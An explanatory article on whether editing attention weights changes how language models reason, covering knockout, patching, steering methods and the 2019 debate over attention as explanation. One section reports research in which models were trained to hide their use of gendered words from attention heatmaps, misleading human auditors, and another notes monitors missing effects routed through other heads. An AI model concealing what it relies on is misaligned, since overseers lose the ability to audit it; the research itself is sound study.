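# Does changing attention weights change how a language model reasons?

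## What attention weights do and how they can be changed

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, neural networks in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions. Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each position draws on every other. The model computes new weights for every input, and anyone with access to its internals can overwrite them while it runs.

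Some researchers overwrite attention weights to steer a model, for instance to make it follow an instruction it would otherwise neglect. Others edit the weights to study how the model works. Besides reporting that the output changed, both groups often name a route inside the model by which the edit took effect, and they sometimes describe that route as reasoning. Judging these explanations requires some knowledge of what an attention weight multiplies and what else changes when one weight changes.

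### Tokens, layers and heads

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, or patches of an image in a vision-language model. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer adds its result to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and holds the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added.

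A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. For example, the vector at the last word of a sentence can contain information about the first word only because attention moved it there.

Attention consists of many heads working in parallel. The audio models that Das (2026) studied in *Inherited Heads* have 1,024 or 1,600 heads each. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how, at every step, a head reads from the residual streams at the current and earlier positions and writes the information it gathers into the current one. The model adds the heads' outputs together, so researchers can interfere with one head and leave the others running.

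### The attention equation

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four matrices, which training sets and which stay the same from then on. Three of them turn each $x_i$ into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The attention score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ measures how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$, with $d$ standing for the length of the key vector:

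$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax function then turns scores into attention weights, and the head adds up the values in those proportions and writes the result through its fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The sums stop at $i$ because this type of language model cannot use later positions. For each $i$, the weights add up to 1. A head's attention pattern is the set of all its weights on one input.

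In the equations, queries and keys set the pattern, which is where the head reads, while values and the output projection set the content it writes. Interpretability researchers call these two halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes QK as selecting the source and OV as copying its content.

Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads and what it carries are separable within that head, but they are less separable across layers. An early head's output to the residual stream can enter a later head's queries and keys and change where that head reads, or enter its values and change what it carries. Editing only one attention pattern in layer 10 can therefore change both the patterns and the contents in layer 20.

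### Edits to the pattern

An attention edit is any direct change to attention scores or weights while the model runs. The simplest edit adds a constant $b$ to chosen scores before the softmax. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, this multiplies the weight of each chosen position relative to any unedited position by $e^b$. Das used this edit on recordings in which six people speak in turn. In a hundred heads, Das added a constant $B$ to the scores of every position in one speaker's segment and subtracted $B$ from those in the other five. At $B = 5$, which Das describes as a mild shift, the weight of each position in the chosen segment grows by a factor of about 148 relative to the prompt text and about 22,000 relative to the other speakers.

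Other methods rescale the weights after the softmax. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for an earlier method of this kind, PASTA, which multiplies the weights on highlighted tokens by a factor greater than 1 and then divides the row by a normalising constant. If the row again sums to 1, a factor of $e^b$ gives exactly the same weights as a bias of $b$. The practical difference is that PASTA needs the whole matrix of weights in memory, which fast implementations of attention never store. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by editing keys, replacing $k_j$ with $k_j + gPk_j$, where $P$ is a matrix that picks out directions associated with relevance and $g$ sets the strength. This edit also adds a term to the score, but the size of the term depends on the query.

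*Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) combines two kinds of change to link each rule's label in a logic problem to the rule's text. One parameter strengthens those links in proportion to the existing attention, and a second adds the same amount everywhere.

Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) did this by setting the relevant score to minus infinity, which makes its exponential, and therefore the attention weight, zero. The intervention covered all heads across a window of layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J) while the model completed sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right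 answer by up to 60%. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) used knockout to stop the answer options in multiple-choice questions from attending to the passage. Average accuracy over 21 models fell from 69.26% to 42.46%.

A knockout does more than take something away. The remaining weights must still sum to 1, so each grows by the factor $1/(1 - a_R)$, where $a_R$ is the total weight removed. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, build this into a formula that estimates the effect of a knockout without running it:

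$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} a_j (G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - a_R}$$

Here $R$ is the set of blocked positions, $G_j$ is the rate at which the model's support for a word rises with the weight on position $j$, and $\bar{G}$ is the attention-weighted average of those rates. Subtracting $\bar{G}$ accounts for the weight that moves to the other positions. Blocking a position therefore matters only to the extent that the position differs from what the head would read instead.

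Two further edits act on whole attention patterns. One replaces a head's pattern with the one it had on another prompt and leaves its values unchanged. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) did this in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, using pairs of prompts that ask the same factual question. One prompt in each pair contains a passage that argues for a wrong answer, and the other contains a neutral sentence.

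A researcher can also freeze attention patterns by recording them in one run and imposing them in a second run with something else changed. Any effect that remains did not need the patterns to change. Elhage and colleagues introduced freezing as a thought experiment, and Anthropic's researchers later built it into their attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how internal features influence one another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a limitation of freezing with a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". With patterns frozen, the graph shows that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that word rather than another.

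### Ablation, patching and steering vectors

Several common interventions affect attention heads without being attention edits, and reports of results do not always keep them apart.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the two usual ways to ablate a head, which are to set its output to zero or to its average over a dataset. Both discard the head's attention pattern along with the content it moves. Geva and colleagues used both knockout and ablation in one study. They used knockout to find where information travels between positions, and zeroed the output of whole attention or MLP sublayers to find which of them built up the description of the subject.

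Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another and measures the change in output. Sun and colleagues ran each model on the persuasive prompt, swapped in a single head's output from the neutral prompt, and recorded how far the probability of the correct option rose. A large rise means the head matters for the effect. It does not show whether the head read from a different place or found different content in the same place, so they then patched the attention pattern alone. Path patching is a narrower version that replaces only the effect of one component on another along a chosen route.

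Steering vectors change the residual stream rather than the attention equation. The researcher adds a fixed vector $u$, times a strength $c$, at some layer, so that $x_i$ becomes $x_i + cu$. Every later query, key, value and MLP output is then computed from a changed input. This may change attention patterns, but the vector's effect doesn't necessarily depend on that change. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) froze all attention scores while steering models towards or away from refusing requests, and performance fell by only 8.83%.

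### A head with three tokens

A small example shows how easy it is to explain an edit's effect wrongly. Suppose a head reads from token A, token B and an attention sink, which is a position (usually the first token) that receives much attention but contributes little content. Their scores are 1, 1 and 3, and their values are the single numbers 1, 1 and 0. If we leave out the output projection, the head's output is the weighted sum of the values.

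| Intervention | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on sink | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.213 |
| Add 2 to A's score | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.532 |
| Move 0.05 of weight from B to A | 0.157 | 0.057 | 0.787 | 0.213 |
| Knock out B | 0.119 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Knock out the sink | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Zero the head's output | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0 |

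Adding 2 to A's score more than doubles the output. Of the 0.362 in weight that A gained, 0.319 (88%) came from the sink and only 0.043 from B, so it would be misleading to say that the head now reads A instead of B. The output also rose by 0.319, the amount the sink lost. Moving weight from B to A doesn't change the output, because the two carry the same value; the third line of the table shows such a transfer on its own. The edit worked because it activated a head that was mostly idle. Das writes that a bias of this type "does not create attention; it moves it", and in one of the audio models measured most of the gain coming from the sink and the prompt.

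Knocking out B illustrates the formula from *WISH*. B contributed 0.107 to the output, but the output falls by 0.094 because A receives a little of the freed weight. The formula gives the same figure, $0.107 \times (1 - 0.213) / (1 - 0.107) \approx 0.094$. Knocking out the sink has by far the largest effect of any knockout here, so ranking positions by knockout effect would put the sink first, even though it contributes nothing to the output.

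All of this depends on the sink's value being 0. If its value were 1, like the others, the output would be 1 under every possible attention pattern, and no attention edit could change it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of sink in pretrained vision transformers. Sinks with values near zero let a head add almost nothing, even though the softmax makes its weights sum to 1. Sinks with values of ordinary size send a shared signal to many positions at once. The two kinds can look alike on a map of attention weights.

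### Five claims about an edit

Suppose a researcher edits some heads to attend more to A, and the model's answer changes. The report of that result may make any of these claims, each of which generally takes more evidence than the one above it:

1. The edit changes the output.
2. It does so through the edited attention.
3. It acts along the named pathway, meaning the particular heads, redirection and later components that the researcher credits.
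4. The unedited model uses that pathway when it answers on its own.
5. The edit changes the model's reasoning.

Comparing outputs before and after the edit is enough for claim 1, provided the edit reached the model. Das cites work on a driving model in which an audit found that the bias had silently never reached one part of the system. Das therefore checked in every run that edited and unedited attention differed.

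Claim 2 is automatically true at the edited head when the edit acts directly on attention scores. It needs testing when the intervention also changes the residual stream, or when the effect has passed through enough later layers that changed contents could be causing it. In those cases, the attention pattern is a candidate mediator, an internal variable through which part of the effect may pass, and the size of that part has to be measured.

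The three-token head satisfies claims 1 and 2 and fails claim 3 if the named pathway is "from B to A". A named pathway can also be correct but leave out most of the process. In *Gaze Heads* (2026), Gandikota and Bau report that one edit to 100 heads makes a vision-language model describe whichever region of an image they choose. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compared those 100 heads with the heads it found were used in a related task, and the overlap was mostly in one step. The 100 included 23 of the 32 heads that read the region about to be described, but only 4 of the 16 that relay information between steps and none of the 16 that choose the output language.

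Claim 4 is about an unmodified model. Without intervention, the toy head sends 79% of its attention to the sink. Forcing it to attend to A shows what the head can do but gives little evidence of what it usually does. Patching gives better evidence here because it installs a pattern the model itself produced on a real prompt, although combining that pattern with the rest of a different run may still be unnatural.

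Claim 5 depends on what counts as reasoning, which includes at least the steps by which the model gets from the question and the evidence to an answer. An edit can change the answer without changing those steps. Sun and colleagues say the heads they found copy whichever option they attend to and do not compute the answer. If so, redirecting those heads changes which option they copy. The ranking of the claims is also not strictly logical, because claim 5 could be true and claim 4 false if an edit made a model reason in a way it never does unaided.

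Researchers make claims at all of these levels, often in the same paper. Gandikota and Bau call their heads a "causal control surface". Sun and colleagues claim a full "causal pathway", from persuasive keywords through early heads to the ones that copy the answer. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) calls attention mechanisms the "primary drivers" of models' reasoning and lists safety, factual recall and task performance among the reasons people steer them. It matters which claim is true because different uses depend on different claims. A developer who wants a model to describe the left half of a picture needs only claim 1 and some assurance that nothing else broke. Sun and colleagues need more than claim 1 because they hope to detect persuasion as it overrides a model's knowledge, intervene on the responsible pathway, and predict which inputs will trigger it. A monitor built for that purpose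 would watch the heads they identified. If persuasion in an unedited model worked through other heads, the monitor would miss it and the model would still give the wrong answer.

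## The view that attention weights do not explain predictions

Researchers read attention weights as explanations years before they edited them to steer large language models. They coloured each input word by the weight a model gave it and presented the resulting heatmap as the reason for the prediction. If a classifier labelled a film review negative and gave "waste" the most weight, the heatmap suggested that "waste" was the reason. In 2019 several groups tested this practice, and most rejected it. Their debate is relevant to attention edits because much of it concerned what to conclude when changing the weights leaves the prediction the same.

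The main experiments used small text classifiers, not large language models. Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that most of the debate concerned classifiers built on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer averages the hidden states according to its weights, and the classifier predicts from that average. These models therefore had one set of attention weights per text, whereas a large transformer has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, each with its own weights. The BiLSTM also mixes information between words before the attention layer, so the hidden state for "waste" may contain information from anywhere in the review.

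### Do the weights track importance?

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should give a different prediction. They tested both properties on text classification, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

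Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as a word's input changes slightly, and they computed it with the attention weights fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when a word is deleted. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by each measure, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, attention in the BiLSTM had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, the correlation with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

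Jain and Wallace then replaced the BiLSTM with a simple averaging model, which processes each word separately before the attention layer. The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both IMDB and the newsgroup posts. This suggests that much of the mismatch comes from the recurrent network. Its hidden states already combine many words before the attention layer weights them, but the heatmap assigns each weight to a single word.

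"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledged that neither gradients nor leave-one-out gives a word's true importance, and that a long tail of irrelevant words can add noise to Kendall's tau. But noise probably doesn't fully explain the weak correlation with attention, because it should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

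Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that the weights identify which of the hidden states entering the attention layer matter to the model's output, whatever words those states represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the classification layer again. Zeroing the highest weight usually changed the output more than zeroing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of test cases, depending on the dataset, neither changed the model's decision.

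They also removed items one after another until the decision changed. The better a ranking reflects importance, the fewer removals this should take. Ranking items by gradient (here, how fast the model's score for its decision changes with each weight) often took fewer removals than ranking them by attention weight. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. They tested only the last attention layer of classifiers, and warned that multi-headed attention might behave differently.

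The type of attention also matters. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) measured how much information each hidden state carries about the model's output and compared this with the state's attention rank. The two matched best for additive attention, which most of the 2019 classifiers used, especially on top of a BiLSTM. They matched less well for scaled dot-product attention, the kind used in transformers. The models tested were small classifiers, and even a perfect match would only show that attention identifies informative hidden states, not informative words.

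### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested their second property by changing the attention weights in trained models. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in output. In one negative review, where the model had put most of its attention on the word "waste", shuffling changed the output by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then searched for weights that differed from the original as much as possible while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. For a single alternative $\tilde{a}$ to the original weights $a$, the search solves

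$$\max_{\tilde{a}} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{a}, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{a}), \hat{y}(a)\big) \le \epsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of weights are and cannot exceed about 0.69. TVD, the total variation distance, measures how far the prediction $\hat{y}$ moves. The limit on that movement, $\epsilon$, was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence was close to the maximum. In the negative review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the prediction did not change. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

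The results differed on one dataset, where a model used hospital discharge summaries to decide whether patients had diabetes. Changing the attention weights often changed the model's positive diagnoses. Jain and Wallace suspected that these diagnoses depended on a few telltale words, so a model that stopped attending to those words would lose its evidence.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's replies

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but disputed what Jain and Wallace concluded from changing the weights.

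Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that a model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had constructed new weights for each text separately. Nobody had shown that any single model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. On IMDB, one such model had an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights and an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original.

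The objection was fair, but answering it did not show that attention weights explain predictions, because coherent models with quite different attention do exist. They are harder to find than the search on individual texts had suggested, and Wiegreffe and Pinter called that earlier result a considerable exaggeration. They also retrained the ordinary model from different random starting points. On diabetes summaries with a negative label, this alone produced quite different weights, so a large divergence there means little.

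Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. When they forced the BiLSTM to weight all hidden states equally, F1 on AG News (telling world news from business news) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, while on the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If equal weights work nearly as well as learned ones, it is no surprise that shuffled weights do too. This explains Jain and Wallace's result on the two news datasets, which Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped from their later tests, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the heatmaps. A heatmap of a news article looks just as informative as one of a discharge summary, so readers can't tell from it that the model barely needed the weights.

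Their most philosophical objection was that if attention offers one explanation of a prediction, finding another doesn't make it false. To test whether the alternative attention weights were equally good, they built a diagnostic model that processes each word without its context and combines the words using weights supplied to it in advance. The table gives the F1 scores from this test beside those for the BiLSTM.

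| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned attention | BiLSTM, equal weights | Diagnostic model, BiLSTM's weights | Diagnostic model, equal weights | Diagnostic model, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |
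| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The BiLSTM's learned weights helped the diagnostic model on every dataset tested. On IMDB, the model scored 0.905 with the learned weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights, which were worse than equal weights. The adversarial weights did less harm on Anemia, partly because they had stayed closer to the originals there. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words are useful.

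This does not show that the BiLSTM relied on those words. The adversarial IMDB weights came from a BiLSTM that scored 0.905 even though the words at the positions it attended to were a poor guide to the label. Its recurrent layers had presumably carried evidence from other words to those positions. The diagnostic model has no recurrent layers, so it cannot show what information a model with them uses.

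### Plausible and faithful explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the dispute depends partly on whether someone wants a plausible explanation, which gives a person a convincing reason for the output, or a faithful one, which describes the process that produced it. If plausibility is enough, Jain and Wallace's finding that very different weights can give the same prediction does not count against attention, and the proper test is to ask people whether the explanation is convincing. Jain and Wallace wanted faithfulness, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that the finding is a reasonable concern by that standard.

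Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) tried to make attention more faithful by training recurrent models to keep each hidden state close to its own word. This addresses a real cause of unfaithful attention. But they define faithful attention as attention to the words a human reader would judge relevant. That is a test of plausibility, since a model can reach the right answer from words no human reader would pick.

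Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, separated the two properties deliberately. They trained models to tell physicians from surgeons using short biographies, in data where gender was a useful clue. They added a penalty to the training objective for attending to a set $I$ of gendered words:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in I} a_j\Big)$$

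The penalty grows as more attention goes to those words, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. One of the models was BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. Its average attention to gendered words fell from 13.9% to less than 0.001%, while its accuracy stayed at 97.2%. BERT reached 95.0% when the biographies contained no gendered words, so the penalised model was still using them.

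Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students attention heatmaps from versions of a BiLSTM. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced none, and they rated those heatmaps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. The sample was tiny, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

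The models had learned to avoid the penalty while still using the information. In a related task, the BiLSTM had moved the information to neighbouring positions, so it still identified gender correctly in over 99% of texts after Pruthi and colleagues set the attention weights on gendered words to zero. A simpler model that could not move information learned longer vectors for the gendered words, which still affected its predictions when multiplied by tiny weights.

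These weights are better evidence than Jain and Wallace's against treating attention heatmaps as explanations, because working models produced them without anyone overwriting the weights. However, the models were trained to hide something, and the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces misleading weights. It still means that an auditor cannot clear a model of bias by looking at its attention.

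### What the weight multiplies

An attention weight is only one factor in what a position contributes, because the weight multiplies a vector that can be long or short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole contribution, $\lVert a_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert$. They applied this to BERT, whose heads often put very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. The vectors at those positions were short, and across heads and texts, the larger the weight on a separator, the shorter the vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). Earlier researchers had found that changing the weights on separators barely affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by the shortness of the vectors, since changing the weight on a short vector changes the contribution very little.

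BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while attention weight had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction, and two long contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel out.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, gave a mathematical reason why different weights can have the same effect. Suppose a head reads $n$ positions and its values have $d$ dimensions. A change $\delta_j$ to the weights leaves the head's output exactly as it was if

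$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

The first condition gives $d$ equations, and the second, which keeps the total weight at 1, gives one more. With more than $d + 1$ positions there are more unknowns than equations, so non-zero solutions exist, and a small enough one keeps every weight positive. A BERT head has 64 dimensions, so on a text of 512 tokens, each row of weights can change in at least 447 independent directions without affecting the output.

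Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the output. They call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, the subtraction removed the large peak on separator tokens. Effective attention also resembled raw attention less as texts got longer.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) identifies a gap in the proof. A model cannot produce every possible set of weights, because it computes them from queries and keys, and the size of those vectors limits the possible patterns. The weights are therefore less arbitrary than Brunner and colleagues had suggested, though the paper still finds that they need not be unique. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) accepts that the problem is real for long inputs, but it proposes a different correction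 from effective attention, which can contain negative weights.

The limit on queries and keys doesn't restrict edits to attention, because an edit can set weights that the model could never have computed. Two edits to a head can therefore look quite different on a heatmap but have the same effect on the model.

### Unchanged outputs and causal roles

Attention could still have a causal role despite these results. Suppose a news story mentions a football score in two sentences, and either is enough to label it as sport. Moving attention from one sentence to the other doesn't change the label, but the model still needs to attend to at least one of them. Serrano and Smith suggested that such redundancy partly explains why removing the item with the highest attention weight so rarely changed a decision.

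Likewise, in the three-token head from the previous section, moving weight from B to A did not affect the output, but moving it from the sink to A did. A search for changes that leave the output the same will find the first kind of move and miss the second. The weights play no causal role only if no change to them affects the output. The diabetes results rule that out for the BiLSTM, and the knockout experiments in the previous section rule it out for large language models.

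It is also wrong to infer that a heatmap is faithful because attention affects the output. Pruthi and colleagues tested English-to-German translation using BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference. A model with ordinary attention scored 24.4, and one forced to weight all the source words equally scored 18.5, so attention substantially improved the translations. They then penalised a model for attending to the source words that match each translated word. Its attention to those words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, yet it still scored 23.7. Attention mattered to this model, but anyone who used its heatmap to tell which English word produced each German word would often have been wrong.

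Even if attention weights influence a prediction, a heatmap of them is faithful only if the weights rank positions by how much they contribute and each position represents the word displayed there. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) lists the second requirement among the assumptions behind attention-based explanations. Brunner and colleagues tested it in BERT and found that it partly holds. The word at a position usually remained the largest contributor to that position's vector, but its share shrank with every layer as information from other words came in.

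Bastings and Filippova thought the debate was about the wrong tool. If a developer wants to know which input words mattered, saliency methods address that question directly. One such method multiplies the gradient at each word by the word's input vector, which takes into account the entire path from input to output, while attention captures only one point on that path. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd that researchers kept judging attention by its agreement with gradients when they could have used the gradients themselves.

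This argument is strong when the goal is to rank words, though saliency methods have problems too. Methods that delete words produce text unlike anything the model saw in training, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Readers can also learn little from a list of scores about how the model combined the words. Bastings and Filippova still considered attention's role inside a model a legitimate subject, and a developer who plans to edit attention needs to understand that role. They mention a more radical objection by Grimsley and colleagues, who deny that anyone can change attention while holding the rest of a network constant.

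### Tests on large language models

Kadem and Zheng credit this debate with moving researchers from observing attention to intervening on it. But *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the main studies largely used encoder models that classify text, so it is unclear how far their conclusions apply to models that generate text.

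Raw attention weights still rank the importance of tokens poorly in these newer models. *Contribution Weights* (2026) compares them with three alternatives, including attention weighted by vector length. Another alternative, contribution weights, also takes direction into account, so it accounts for contributions that cancel each other out. The experiment removed the tokens that each measure ranked lowest and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text, such as school maths problems. Contribution weights beat the other three measures for every model, dataset and removal rate tested.

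Simple corrections can make attention weights much better explanations. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) compares attention with gradient-based saliency on problems that a model solves by writing out intermediate steps, and finds that the two behave very similarly. The researchers first set the weight on the first token to zero, because this usual attention sink makes the other weights hard to read. They compare only example heatmaps, so the result is only suggestive. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, score input tokens by how consistently they receive the highest attention across layers. They report faithfulness comparable to more complex methods, with 22% less memory and 30% less latency.

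Other researchers combine attention weights with interventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) uses activation patching to measure a head's effect on the answer. It then multiplies that effect by the head's attention to each token and the length of the token's value vector, so a token scores highly only if an influential head attends to it. The patching supports the claim that the head affects the answer, but the method still relies on attention weights and vector lengths to divide that effect among the tokens.

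*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) avoids that assumption. Its method, AT2, treats the attention weights of different heads as features and learns how much to count each one when predicting the effect of removing part of the source text. It matches the quality of earlier methods that need far more computation. Attention in a large language model is evidently informative about what the model uses, but the weights alone don't show which heads to count, so AT2 has to learn this from removal experiments.

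## The view that attention weights can be used to steer a model

Since 2023, some researchers have wanted to change a model's attention weights rather than interpret them, which was the aim in the 2019 debate. They hold that when a model overlooks an instruction or a fact in its prompt, the cause is often too little attention to that text, and that giving the text a larger share of attention will make the model act on it. Venkateswaran and Contractor, in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, describe their aim as "aligning the model's perceived importance of different prompt tokens with user intent".

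This view has a sound basis in the architecture, because an earlier word can contribute to the answer only through attention. Most objections to heatmaps also don't apply to steering, which requires only one change to the weights that moves the output in the desired direction, even if many other changes would not affect it.

### Reweighting marked text

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, started from the observation that writers emphasise text with bold and italics, which language models of the time largely failed to pick up. When they put asterisks around an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format, LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON in 19% of cases, compared with 60% without the asterisks. Their method, PASTA, lets the user mark a set of tokens $G$ and applies the emphasis inside the model. In each selected head, it shrinks the weight on every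 unmarked token and then rescales the row to sum to 1:

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{m_j\, a_{ij}}{\sum_l m_l\, a_{il}}, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \in G \\ 0.01 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This has the same effect as multiplying the marked weights by 100 before rescaling, or adding about 4.6 to the marked scores before the softmax. A head that gave the instruction 5% of its attention now gives it 84%. The ratios between the marked tokens' weights stay the same, which is why Zhang and colleagues preferred multiplying to adding a constant to each weight. They also advise against a factor of zero, because the head would then attend only to the marked text.

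To choose which heads PASTA would steer, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, steered one head at a time, and ranked the heads on each task by how well the model did. They then kept the heads that ranked near the top on every task. In LLaMA-7B, this left 25 to 86 of the 1,024 heads, depending on the cut-off.

Two of the tasks tested whether the model followed an instruction, one to answer in JSON and the other to replace "he" and "she" with "they". In the other two, the marked text was evidence. The Bias in Bios task is to name a person's occupation, and the edit emphasised the first sentence of the biography, which states the occupation. In the CounterFact task, the model reads an old fact and a new one that contradicts it, for instance that Kevin Garnett used to play basketball but now plays baseball, and the edit emphasised the new one.

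LLaMA-7B averaged 67.3 across these tasks with an ordinary prompt and 73.5 with three worked examples in the prompt. PASTA raised the average to 95.5, but with heads chosen partly on the task being tested. With heads chosen only on the other three tasks, the average was 85.9, which is the more informative figure. On CounterFact, steering those heads raised the share of cases in which the model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one from 58.5% to 98.8%.

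The method can also steer a model too strongly. An older model, GPT-J, went from 29% valid JSON to 92%, but the share of answers that were valid and named the right occupation fell from 25% to 19%. The model followed the formatting instruction but no longer used the biography reliably. This was partly due to which heads PASTA steered, because heads chosen for the JSON task alone gave 86% valid answers and 79% correct ones. Steering every head in LLaMA-7B made its JSON output worse than no steering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that steering every head amplifies the marked text at the expense of other information the model needs, and they recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

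*Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, which introduced PASTA, also says that steering the selected heads works because they help encode the marked information, while steering unrelated heads disrupts their original functions. That may be true, but the selection procedure doesn't test it, because PASTA picks heads whose steering improves the score, regardless of what they do in the unedited model.

### Editing keys before the scores

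Li and colleagues call their key-editing method, which avoids PASTA's memory cost, SEKA. They prepare the edit once for each model:

1. They give the model a passage by itself, with a question it answers, and with an irrelevant question, and record the keys of the same tokens each time.
2. In each head, they compare the keys from the passage alone with those from the relevant question. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to rank the directions in which two sets of vectors vary together, gives the strongest shared directions. These define a projection $P^+$.
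3. They repeat the comparison with the irrelevant question and keep the weakest directions, which define $P^-$.
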